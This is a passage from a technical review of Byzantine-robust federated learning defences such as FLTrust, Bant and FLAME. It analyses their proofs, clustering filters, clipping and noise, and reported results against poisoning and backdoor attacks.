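| 1 | 0.866 | 1.866 |

The factor exceeds 1 for every k. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number itself, so the factor is at least 1 − k²/4 + k, and k is always larger than k²/4. The bound therefore grows each round. At k = 0.1, even with a perfect root dataset, it is more than 12,000 times the starting distance after 100 rounds. The printed formula also fails, because a negative ρ makes the supposed final distance, 12αΔ₁/ρ, negative.

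A different learning rate does not rescue the proof. For a general α, the inequality from which Cao and colleagues derive the square root gives a factor of at least

√(1 − αμ + α²L²) + 2αL

Because μ ≤ L, the expression under the square root is at least 1 − αL + α²L²/4 = (1 − αL/2)². The factor is therefore at least 1 + 1.5αL, which exceeds 1 for any positive learning rate.

*Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, raises a different objection, that the theorem assumes all clients sample from the same distribution, although FLTrust is meant for federated learning, where data are usually non-IID. The objection is fair to the theorem as stated, but the proof never uses the honest clients' data. It compares the global update with the server update and the server update with the true gradient, so it could not show that the clients contribute anything even if the algebra were correct.

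The neural networks in the experiments are outside the theorem in any case, since their error is not convex. Only the logistic regression on HAR comes near its conditions, and there the root dataset is far too small for a useful bound. The formula for Δ₁ is

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

where σ₁ is the spread of the gradient noise from single examples, |D₀| is the number of root examples and d is the number of parameters. The HAR model has 561 inputs and six outputs, hence about 3,400 parameters. With 100 root examples, Δ₁ is about 11 times σ₁. Bringing it down to σ₁ would take some 12,000 root examples, and the whole HAR dataset has 10,299.

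### Why an acute angle is not enough

The trouble starts in the proof's first step, which limits the difference between the global update g and the true gradient ∇F:

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3 ‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2 ‖∇F‖

In the proof, g and the server's g₀ have the opposite sign from an update, so they can be compared with the gradient. If the root dataset were perfect, so that g₀ = ∇F, the first term would vanish, but the second would still permit an error twice as long as the gradient. The reversed gradient, −∇F, has an error of exactly that size. The inequality would therefore allow a global update in the direction that increases the loss fastest, even though FLTrust rules this out by setting negative scores to zero.

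The acute angle gives a tighter limit. Since g is no longer than g₀ and lies within 90 degrees of it, the distance between them is less than √2, or about 1.41, times the length of g₀. This limit is still too loose, because even gradient descent with the exact gradient can't be guaranteed to multiply the distance to the optimum by less than 1 − αμ per round, and adding an error of 1.41αL takes that factor above 1 again. A stricter test, such as Cao and Lai's, leaves more room for a proof because it keeps g close to g₀.

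The problem goes beyond loose algebra, as a simple convex example shows. Let F(w) = ‖w‖²/2, which has its minimum at (0, 0), so that μ = L = 1 and the proof's learning rate is 0.5. The global model is at (1, 0), and a perfect root dataset gives the exact server update, (−1, 0). Suppose every client is malicious and sends (−0.1, 0.995). The cosine similarity between this update and the server update is 0.1, which is low but positive, so the attackers' update becomes the global update. The model moves to (0.95, 0.50), and its distance from the minimum grows from 1 to 1.07. If the attackers continue at the same angle, the distance doubles in about ten rounds.

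With a learning rate below 0.2, this particular update would move the model closer to the minimum. But the attackers can respond by lowering their cosine similarity to 0.01, and for any fixed learning rate they can choose a similarity low enough for the attack to work. FLTrust therefore cannot have a convergence guarantee that holds for an arbitrary number of malicious clients, which fits what Perifanis and Pavlidis found when every client was malicious.

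If ten of 100 clients are honest and send the exact gradient step, each has a trust score of 1. Against 90 attackers scoring 0.1, they hold 53% of the weight, and with the learning rate of 0.5 the distance falls by about a quarter in one round. A useful theorem would have to assume some honest clients and a minimum for their trust scores. That minimum depends on how well the root data match the clients' data and how much honest clients differ from one another.

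### Proofs that rest on the loss

The proof for Zeno, which tests gradients on a few clean examples that the server draws afresh each round, wrongly assumes that the new model's error on those examples equals its true error on average. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that this holds only for a model chosen independently of the examples. The new model depends on them because the server used them to decide which gradients to keep.

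Their own method, Bant, also tests steps instead of comparing directions. The server keeps a small set of trial data, on which the model x has an error f̂(x). For the gradient gᵢ from client i and step size γ, it computes

θᵢ = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γgᵢ)

which is how much the error would fall if the server took that client's step alone. It sets negative values to zero, divides by their sum, and blends the result with the client's weight from the previous round, so that an honest client with one unlucky batch does not lose all influence. Any gradient that raises the trial error is left out of that round, whatever weight its sender has built up. In the bowl example Bant would reject the malicious update, because it raises the error from 0.5 to 0.575. The price is that the server must run the model on the trial data for every client.

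In a variant called AutoBant, the server searches for the weights that give the lowest trial error after the combined step. Equal weights for the honest clients and none for the others are among the options, so whatever it picks does at least as well on the trial data. This is why the proof can go through with a single honest client. For step sizes up to 1/(13L), and without requiring convexity, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most

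4(f̂(x⁰) − f̂(x̂*))/(γT) + 6Lγσ²/G + 3δ₁ + 2ζ(N)

where x̂* is the best model for the trial data. The first term vanishes as training goes on. The second comes from the noise in the clients' batches, and falls as the number of honest clients G rises. The other two remain: δ₁ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from the average, and ζ(N) is the cost of having only N trial examples, which falls roughly as 1/N. So the guarantee also weakens when the clients' data diverge, and the server's own data have to be similar to theirs.

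### Public data at the server

Molodtsov and colleagues used trial data from outside the federation. Five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 electrocardiograms, were the clients and trained a model to detect heart abnormalities. The server's data were 100 records from PTB-XL, a public collection. The table gives results for atrial fibrillation, scored by the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Percentages are the share of clients that are malicious.

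| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 60% | Random gradients, 60% | Reversed average, 80% | *A Little Is Enough* attack, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.956 | 0.262 | 0.348 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.617 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

A hundred public records were evidently enough for Bant. FLTrust handled flipped labels but collapsed under two of the attacks, and Molodtsov and colleagues say this is because it relies on an honest majority. This explanation cannot be right, because FLTrust's rule does not require an honest majority and FLTrust did worst when only two of the five clients were malicious.

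The reversed-average attack suggests a better explanation: the server update was probably too noisy, or too poorly matched to the hospitals' data, to serve as a reference. In this attack, the attackers send the honest average multiplied by −0.5. FLTrust gives such an update a score of zero unless the server update points more than 90 degrees away from the honest average. For the attack to succeed, the server update must have pointed that far away in many rounds.

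### Synthetic data and data from another source

*Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) calls a root dataset difficult to obtain in large distributed systems, and *GuardFed* (2025) considers it often infeasible for a single server to collect a large enough one. *GuardFed* instead generates more rows of tabular data from a few real ones. It fits a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how each column is distributed and how the columns vary together, and draws new rows from it. The server then scores clients on the resulting data. The new rows add no information about people missing from the original sample.

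Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) tested how poor the server's data can be in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, they made 900 examples by printing characters in a cursive font at various sizes and angles, using only upper or lower case for each letter. For CIFAR-10, they took 900 photographs from another dataset, STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. A model trained on the server's data alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

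In each round the server receives updates from 20 of 450 clients (EMNIST) or 20 of 1,000 (CIFAR-10) and may filter them. An angle filter drops updates with a negative cosine similarity, as FLTrust does, but does not weight the rest. A loss filter scores each update by its estimated reduction of the error on the server's data, minus a penalty for length, and drops the lowest-scoring half. The server then takes the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the remaining updates) and limits the median's length. Finally, it can train the resulting model for a few steps on its own data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on strongly non-IID data when half of the malicious clients reverse their updates and the other half train on wrong labels.

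| Filter | Server also trains | EMNIST, 30% malicious | EMNIST, 60% | CIFAR-10, 30% | CIFAR-10, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 81.5 | 4.8 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| Angle | No | 69.1 | 14.3 | 43.6 | 11.1 |
| Loss | No | 67.1 | 2.2 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| None | Yes | 81.7 | 7.8 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| Angle | Yes | 82.6 | 37.7 | 61.8 | 16.1 |
| Loss | Yes | 83.3 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

With 30% of clients malicious, filtering alone lowered accuracy because the geometric median already tolerated that many and the filters removed honest updates. With 60% malicious, combining the loss filter with server training recovered most of the accuracy on EMNIST and much of it on CIFAR-10, but neither helped much alone. The angle filter did much worse than the loss filter. This is directly relevant to FLTrust, which also excludes a client outright only when its cosine similarity is negative.

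The angle filter could fail even without an attack. On a milder non-IID split of EMNIST, when the server's own training had a high weight, accuracy was 85% without a filter and 61% with one. Mai and colleagues explain that the model had settled in a local minimum of the server's error, where the filter rejected the sampled clients' updates and learning stopped. FLTrust leaves the server update out of the average, which makes this failure less likely. Mai and colleagues did not test FLTrust, and neither of the two attacks was designed to get past their filters.

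### Data from the clients

The root dataset would match the clients' data most closely if it were sampled from them. Molodtsov and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a server to hold a representative sample from every device, and note that doing so undermines the privacy for which people adopt federated learning. The sample would also have to be clean, but malicious clients could contribute to it.

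*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) moves trust scoring from the central server to fog nodes, intermediate servers that each handle a group of clients with similar data, so clients no longer all share a single reference. Each node scores only updates that resemble one another, even if the groups differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Rassou and Gonzalez report an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust under the Krum and Trim attacks. The gain depends on sorting clients into similar groups without seeing their data, and an attacker who concentrates malicious clients in one group will face fewer honest ones there.

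## How FLAME finds the majority cluster

FLAME has no root dataset to judge clients by, so its filter looks for a majority among the clients and rejects everyone else. The server then shortens any remaining update that exceeds a maximum length, the clipping bound, and adds noise to the global model, to weaken malicious updates that the filter misses. (An unrelated system from 2025 shares the name FLAME.)

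### Why two groups are not enough

Nguyen and colleagues built the filter to replace an older approach, which sorts the clients' models into two groups and removes the smaller one. Their main example is Auror, a defence that uses K-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups. They also include Krum, although it selects a single update instead of forming groups.

K-means with two clusters splits the clients even when all of them are honest. For example, if five honest clients send updates of equal length at angles of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees, k-means divides them into a group of three and a group of two, and the server discards the two good updates in the smaller group.

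An attacker can also exploit the fixed number of groups. If the attacker adds two clients that plant a backdoor with updates at 60 and 64 degrees, and two that send junk at 170 and 174 degrees, the best division into two groups separates the junk from everything else. The server removes the junk because it is the smaller group, and averages the backdoored updates with the honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this failure with the same combination, in which some clients plant a backdoor and others send random models as decoys.

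Planting several different backdoors has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues use the pigeonhole principle to argue that if there are at least as many backdoors as groups, at least one backdoor will probably end up with the honest clients. The principle guarantees only that two kinds of model share a group, and both could be backdoored. But the attacker chooses how far apart the backdoored models lie and needs only one of them to get through.

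Researchers still propose defences that split clients into two groups. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) describes FLANDRE, which assigns each client's model to one of two clusters and excludes the cluster whose models are farther, on average, from the previous global model. It therefore doesn't assume that the malicious clients form the smaller group. However, it excludes a cluster even in a round with no malicious clients, and an attacker can bring its models closer to the global model by shrinking its updates.

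FLAME looks for one group that holds more than half the clients and treats all other clients as outliers, whether or not they resemble one another. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on IoT-Traffic, a dataset of network traffic from smart-home devices, with 40 malicious clients among 100. They divided the 40 among up to eight backdoors, each meant to make the model overlook one type of attack by the Mirai malware. The filter rejected every malicious model, and backdoor accuracy was 0% throughout.

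### From distances to one cluster

The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients. It passes these distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander that finds regions where points lie close together and labels the points outside them as outliers. HDBSCAN in effect tries every distance at which two points could count as neighbours and looks for groups that persist over a wide range of them. An older algorithm, DBSCAN, requires the user to choose one such distance. A FLAME server would struggle to do so, since the distances between honest clients depend on their data and change during training.

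The documentation of hdbscan, the software library whose implementation Nguyen and colleagues follow, explains the algorithm in five steps:

1. **Adjust the distances.** A single stray point between two groups can join them together. To prevent this, the algorithm replaces the distance d(a, b) by the largest of coreₖ(a), coreₖ(b) and d(a, b), where coreₖ(a) is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour. This pushes points in sparse regions away from all others.
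2. **Build a spanning tree.** The algorithm links all the points with the smallest possible total distance. It adds one link at a time, always the shortest one that connects a new point to the tree. For n points, the tree has n − 1 links.
3. **Build a merge tree.** Starting with every point on its own, the algorithm goes through the links from shortest to longest and merges the two groups that each link joins. The result is a record of which groups exist at each distance.
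4. **Ignore small groups.** When a group splits and one part has fewer points than a minimum size, the algorithm treats those points as dropping out of the larger group.
5. **Choose the most stable groups.** With λ = 1/distance, the stability of a group is the sum, over its points p, of λₚ − λ_birth. Here λ_birth is the value at which the group separates from a larger one, and λₚ is the value at which p leaves it. A group scores high if it has many members that lie close together and far from everyone else.

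Nguyen and colleagues choose two settings, one of which is k = 1. This cancels the adjustment in step 1. A client's distance to its nearest neighbour is never greater than its distance to any other client, so the largest of the three numbers is always d(a, b). The filter therefore has no protection against a client that sits between two groups and links them.

FLAME also raises HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1, where n is the number of clients. Two separate clusters cannot both contain more than half the clients, so HDBSCAN can return only one. With a smaller minimum, it would put the honest clients, the backdoored ones and the decoys in three separate clusters, and the server would still have to work out which was which.

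### Seven clients, worked through

The table gives the cosine distance between each pair of clients, with the five honest ones at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees and the two malicious ones at 60 and 64 degrees.

| | 4° | 8° | 12° | 16° | 60° | 64° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.500 | 0.562 |
| **4°** | | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.441 | 0.500 |
| **8°** | | | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.384 | 0.441 |
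| **12°** | | | | 0.002 | 0.331 | 0.384 |
| **16°** | | | | | 0.281 | 0.331 |
| **60°** | | | | | | 0.002 |

The spanning tree links each client to the next by angle. Five of the six links join clients four degrees apart and have length 0.002436. The sixth joins the clients at 16 and 60 degrees and has length 0.281. Merging along the short links produces a group of five clients and a group of two, and the long link joins these groups.

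For seven clients, n/2 + 1 is 4.5, which rounds down to four, the smallest majority. The malicious pair is therefore too small to form a cluster, which leaves the five honest clients and the group of all seven. Four of the honest clients also form a large enough group, but the fifth joins them at the same distance, so that group's stability is zero. The group of seven lasts from λ = 0 to λ = 1/0.281 = 3.56, so its stability is 7 × 3.56, or about 25. The group of five lasts from 3.56 to 1/0.002436 = 410.5, so its stability is 5 × (410.5 − 3.56), or about 2,035. Because the group of five is more stable, FLAME keeps the five honest clients and rejects the two malicious ones.

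The filter also handles the two cases where K-means failed. If the two clients sending junk at 170 and 174 degrees are added, the minimum cluster size becomes five, and FLAME still selects the same five honest clients by a similar margin. If only the five honest clients are present, FLAME keeps all of them.

### Honest clients that the filter rejects

The last result depends on the honest clients being evenly spaced. How FLAME treats an uneven group depends on details of the software.

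According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, the library returns a single cluster only if the user turns on an option that allows it. FLAME's minimum cluster size makes a single cluster the only possible result, so with the option off, the software would label every client an outlier and the server would have nothing to average. Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum size and k among their settings but not this option, so anyone rebuilding FLAME from the paper has to find it themselves.

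With the option on, the software has to decide which clients belong to the single cluster. Debian's *_tree.pyx*, a copy of the HDBSCAN code in the Python library scikit-learn, keeps only the points that stay in the cluster up to the highest λ at which any member leaves. In the example, all five honest clients leave at the same λ, so the code keeps them all. If the client at 16 degrees moves to 17, it leaves the cluster at λ = 263 and the other four leave at 410.5. The code then labels it an outlier, even though its nearest honest neighbour is five degrees away and the nearest malicious client is 43 degrees away.

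Nguyen and colleagues instead say that HDBSCAN computes a stability for every group that is large enough and returns the group with the highest stability. By the formula above, the five honest clients would score about 1,295 and the four without the outlier about 591, so FLAME would keep all five.

The scikit-learn rule in effect merges clients from the closest pair upwards and stops as soon as a group reaches the minimum size. That group may contain barely more than half the clients. With 100 honest clients and no attacker, a server following this rule could reject up to 49 of them, so FLAME would share the fault that Nguyen and colleagues found in two-group defences.

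The FLAME paper includes a test with only honest clients, which suggests that rejecting some of them can do little harm. The test trained models for six types of smart-home device and counted the rounds needed to reach 99% of the accuracy that training achieved without a defence. FLAME took 1.67 more rounds on average and four more at worst. Rejecting honest clients would probably do more harm when some of them hold data that nobody else has.

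The two rules may also explain why two versions of FLAME gave different results on CIFAR-10. In one version, two servers compute on encrypted models. Building HDBSCAN's spanning tree under encryption takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN and a search for a suitable radius. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) explains that cutting HDBSCAN's merge tree at a given distance yields exactly the clusters that a variant of DBSCAN finds with that radius. If the search stops at the smallest radius that produces a majority, it selects nearly the same clients as the scikit-learn rule. The encrypted version excluded every malicious model, while the standard version accepted a few, as one would expect if the search is stricter than the stability score.

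### Whole models or updates

Nguyen and colleagues are inconsistent about what the filter compares. They describe it as comparing the angles between "model updates", but their cosine distance formula and pseudocode use the vectors Wᵢ, which they define as the clients' complete local models. The extended version, released after the conference, has the same formula and wording.

Comparing updates gives very different cosine distances from comparing complete models, because a model is usually much longer than its update in one round. Suppose the global model is (10, 0), an honest client's update is (1, 0) and a malicious client's update is (0.5, 0.87), which points 60 degrees away. The cosine distance between the two updates is 0.5. The complete models are (11, 0) and (10.5, 0.87), which are less than five degrees apart and have a cosine distance of only 0.003.

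Comparing complete models also makes the result depend on the length of an update. When the server compares updates, an attacker cannot change the cosine distance by scaling up its update. Nguyen and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it does not hold when the server compares complete models. If the malicious client in the example multiplies its update by ten, its model becomes (15, 8.7), which is 30 degrees from the honest model, and the distance rises from 0.003 to 0.134. If the client shrinks its update, its model moves towards the honest one. A filter on complete models would therefore find scaled-up backdoors more easily and shrunken ones less easily.

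Later work suggests that FLAME compares clients' updates. In *FLAIRS*, Li, Rieger and colleagues (2023), three of whom also worked on FLAME, implemented it on a programmable chip. Their implementation subtracts the global model from each client's model, then computes cosine distances from the differences. *FedGraM* (2025), which uses FLAME as a baseline, also describes it as clustering clients by the similarity of their updates. Comparing published results for FLAME still requires checking which version each experiment used.

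Another variant keeps the rule about half the clients but changes how distance is measured. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that cosine similarity becomes less reliable when vectors have very many entries. Its method first uses principal component analysis to reduce the models' parameters to the few dimensions in which the models differ most. It then runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of half the clients. It also weights the clients it keeps by the size of their datasets, so malicious clients can gain influence by lying about that size. Nguyen and colleagues had removed this opportunity.

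### What happens at half

The server cannot tell from distances alone which group of clients is honest, so FLAME assumes the majority is. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by raising the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% in three tasks: image classification, network intrusion detection and next-word prediction. They report that below 50% the filter kept only honest clients and backdoor accuracy was 0%, but above 50% it kept mostly malicious clients and the defence failed.

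When exactly 50% of clients were malicious, FLAME accepted every client because of its minimum cluster size. With 100 clients, a cluster needs at least 51, so neither the 50 honest clients nor the 50 malicious ones can form one alone. If each side forms its own tight group, only the group containing both is large enough. Nguyen and colleagues report that 100% of the accepted clients were honest in this case, but by their own definition the figure should be 50%.

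In the image task, the filter still rejected some malicious clients when they were in the majority. Nguyen and colleagues say this happened because the clients held non-IID data, which made the malicious models differ from one another. But elsewhere they describe their CIFAR-10 data as highly IID, so the explanation is doubtful unless they used a different split for this test.

The filter needs an honest majority, but it can fail even with one. Nguyen and colleagues say that FLAME makes no specific assumptions about how the clients' data are distributed, but the filter depends on honest clients' updates lying closer to one another than to the malicious ones. Suppose five honest clients with varied data send updates at 0, 14, 26, 36 and 44 degrees, and two malicious clients send updates at 50 and 51. Under the scikit-learn rule, the first group to reach four members is the clients at 36, 44,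 50 and 51 degrees, so the server keeps both malicious clients and rejects three of the five honest ones. The stability score favours the group of all seven, which also includes both malicious clients.

### Majorities in a sample of clients

FLAME requires a majority of the clients taking part in each round to be honest. If the server samples only some of the clients, the attacker will sometimes control a much larger share of the sample than of the whole population.

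Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on a changing set of clients, drawing between 60 and 90 at random each round from a population of 100, of which 25 were malicious. FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at 0% in every round. But a malicious majority could never occur in this test, because even in the smallest possible round, of 60 clients, all 25 malicious clients would make up only 42%.

Cross-device systems draw a far smaller fraction of their clients. Suppose that 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random. The number of malicious clients in the round then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a malicious majority is

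P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.047

where k runs from 6 to 10 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of ten. The attacker thus has a majority in about 4.7% of rounds, or one in 21. In a further 10.3% of rounds exactly five of the ten clients are malicious, and FLAME is likely to accept everyone. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the attacker never gets a majority is below 1%.

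The table gives the probability of a malicious majority for other cases.

| Malicious share of the population | 10 clients per round | 20 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 0.06% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 16.6% | 12.8% | 5.7% |

Sampling more clients per round nearly removes the risk that at least half of them are malicious when 30% of all clients are malicious, but it helps much less at 40%. At 0.1%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a realistic ceiling for data poisoning, the risk is practically zero even with ten clients per round. In cross-silo systems every client takes part, so an attacker needs to control half of them.

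The calculation assumes that each client is equally likely to take part. Real devices may be switched off or busy, while an attacker can keep fake clients available at all times, so malicious clients could make up a larger share of a round than of the population.

When the attacker controls a majority of clients, FLAME can do worse than plain averaging. With six malicious clients out of ten, averaging still gives the honest clients 40% of the weight. FLAME needs a cluster of at least six, so if the malicious clients send similar updates, it keeps those six and rejects every honest client. The clipping bound also fails, because it is the median length of all the updates, and six clients out of ten can make that median as large as they want.

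## How FLAME limits the malicious updates that clustering misses

FLAME uses clustering to remove only the most harmful updates, because a filter strict enough to catch every malicious update would also reject many honest ones. It relies on clipping and noise to limit the effect of the malicious updates that remain.

### Clipping at the median length

The server measures the length of every client's update, eᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖, and takes the median as the clipping bound:

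S = median(e₁, …, eₙ)

Each accepted client's update then becomes

min(1, S/eᵢ) gᵢ

FLAME shrinks any update longer than the clipping bound S to length S and leaves shorter ones unchanged. FLTrust also lengthens short updates. FLAME's server then averages the accepted updates with equal weights.

Suppose five honest clients send updates of length 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. One malicious client sends an update of length 12 that points away from the others, and the filter rejects it. A second sends an update of length 10 in a plausible direction, and the filter accepts it. The median of all seven lengths is 1.6, so the server scales the accepted malicious update down to that length, multiplying it by 0.16. When the server averages the six accepted updates, the malicious one moves the global model by about 0.27 (1.6/6) instead of 1.67 (10/6). The server also shortens the longest honest update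 from 1.8 to 1.6.

The median covers all clients, including those the filter rejected. Nguyen and colleagues chose this so that the bound still reflects the lengths of honest updates if the filter has removed honest clients by mistake. As long as most clients are honest, the median lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates, but an attacker can still move it within that range. In the example, the median would be 1.4 without the malicious clients. Their long updates raise it to 1.6, and two very short ones would have lowered it to 1.2.

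Setting the bound at the median shortens about half of all updates in every round, even when nobody attacks. A fixed bound would be hard to choose, however, because honest updates get shorter as training goes on. On the IoT-Traffic data from smart-home devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 kept backdoor accuracy at 0% but also cut main task accuracy to 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, backdoor accuracy reached 100% when malicious clients poisoned at least 35% of their data. The median bound kept backdoor accuracy at 0% and main task accuracy high.

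### Noise in proportion to the median

After averaging, the server adds an independent random number to every parameter of the global model. It draws each number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = λS

where λ is a constant called the noise level factor. Nguyen and colleagues use λ = 0.001 for image classification and next-word prediction, and λ = 0.01 for device traffic. As S shrinks during training, the noise shrinks with it.

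In the example, λ = 0.001 gives σ = 0.0016, which looks negligible beside a median update length of 1.6. But a neural network has many parameters, and the total length of the noise is about σ times the square root of their number. For the three main models in the tests, that comes to:

| Task | Parameters | λ | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 2.7 million | 0.001 | 1.6 × S |
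| Device traffic | 507,000 | 0.01 | 7.1 × S |
| Next-word prediction | 20 million | 0.001 | 4.5 × S |

In each case the noise vector is longer than any single clipped update, but its direction is random, so very little of it opposes any particular malicious update. In the example, the noise along the malicious update's direction is typically about 0.0016, while the update moves the model by 0.27. With 100 accepted clients, one update of length S would move the model by 0.01 × S, which is ten times the typical noise in that direction at λ = 0.001 and about equal to it at λ = 0.01.

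The noise FLAME adds cannot simply cancel a malicious update. Nguyen and colleagues reason that it smooths out the effect of poisoned examples and makes the model less responsive to them, as earlier work had found for centrally trained models. The noise disturbs both the backdoor and the main task, so this works only if the backdoor is more fragile than the main task. In their experiments, raising the noise factor λ lowered both backdoor accuracy and main task accuracy.

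### What the noise test isolates

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much noise a server needs by training on IoT-Traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They tried three noise levels, adding the noise alone, after filtering, or after filtering and clipping. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main task accuracy, in per cent.

| Steps in use | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.08 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
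| Noise only | 100 / 100 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 54.2 |
| Filter and noise | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.1 |
| Filter, clipping and noise | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removes the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, where main task accuracy falls to 54.2%. With all three steps, σ = 0.01 removes the backdoor and main task accuracy is 100%. This is good evidence that removing the backdoor with noise alone reduces main task accuracy too much.

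The test is much weaker evidence that FLAME needs the noise at all. With the filter running, backdoor accuracy was 0% at every noise level, and the test did not include a run without noise. The filter had rejected every malicious model in the test with up to eight backdoors, which used the same dataset and the same numbers of honest and malicious clients. It may have done so here too, in which case there was no backdoor left for the noise to remove.

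The accuracy figures are also hard to explain. At σ = 0.01, main task accuracy was 100% with noise alone and 80.5% when the server also removed malicious models. Adding clipping restored it to 100%, although clipping does not reduce noise of a fixed size. Perhaps the noise levels in the last row are values of the factor λ, which the server multiplies by the median length. The actual noise would then be smaller than in the other rows whenever the median is below 1.

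The effect of clipping and noise is clearer in cases where the filter failed. In a test on device traffic, malicious clients made their models resemble the honest ones, and backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with complete FLAME. On CIFAR-10 the filter let a few malicious models through, and backdoor accuracy was again 0%. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise in both cases, but they added clipping and noise together, so either could be responsible.

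"FLAME: Taming Backdoors in Federated Learning" also varies how non-IID the CIFAR-10 data are. With very non-IID data, the filter did not detect the malicious models, yet backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% and main task accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. The paper attributes this drop to the server setting a higher σ when some malicious models go undetected. But in the formula, σ depends only on λ and the median length of all the updates, so it grows if non-IID data make updates longer, whether or not the filter detects any malicious models. These results come from a single round, when the model had nearly converged.

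### Results against four backdoor attacks

The main tests use four published backdoor attacks, each with its original settings:

- Constrain-and-scale, from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trains the malicious model to stay close to honest ones and then scales it.
- The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into pieces and has different clients plant different pieces.
- The edge-case attack uses rare inputs as triggers.
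- The PGD attack (for projected gradient descent) keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global model during training.

For CIFAR-10 the set-up has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | Main task accuracy, no defence | Main task accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
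| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | IoT-Traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| DBA | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

Main task accuracy on Reddit, where the model predicts the next word a user will type, is only 22.7% even without an attack.

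FLAME brought backdoor accuracy to 4% or less against every attack. Main task accuracy fell by 5.0 points under the edge-case attack and by 3.7 under PGD, so Nguyen and colleagues' claim that FLAME lowers it by less than 0.4% in all experiments holds for constrain-and-scale but not for every attack. They tested three of the four attacks only on CIFAR-10, so the results on language and device data cover just one kind of attack.

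Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against a wide range of backdoors and report that it stopped all of them. The tests covered 13 Mirai backdoors across 24 types of smart-home device, five trigger sentences for next-word prediction, and 90 CIFAR-10 backdoors, one for each way of making the model mistake one of the ten image classes for another. FLAME also withstood one untargeted attack, which Fang and colleagues designed against Krum. That attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 46.72% without a defence, but only to 91.31% with FLAME.

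### Comparison with other defences

Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented six other defences and tested them against constrain-and-scale. Three were Krum, Auror and the median. The fourth was FoolsGold, which treats clients as suspect if their updates are too similar, and the fifth was adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which drops updates whose similarity to the combined update is unusual. The sixth, labelled "clipping and noise" in the table, resembles FLAME without the filter. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main task accuracy, in per cent.

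| Defence | IoT-Traffic | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 100 | – / 92.2 | – / 22.7 |
| No defence | 100 / 100 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 22.6 |
| Krum | 100 / 84.0 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 9.6 |
| FoolsGold | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 52.3 | 0 / 22.5 |
| Auror | 100 / 96.6 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 22.5 |
| AFA | 100 / 87.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 22.4 |
| Clipping and noise | 14.8 / 82.3 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.0 / 18.9 |
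| Median | 0 / 87.7 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 22.0 |
| FLAME | 0 / 99.8 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 22.3 |

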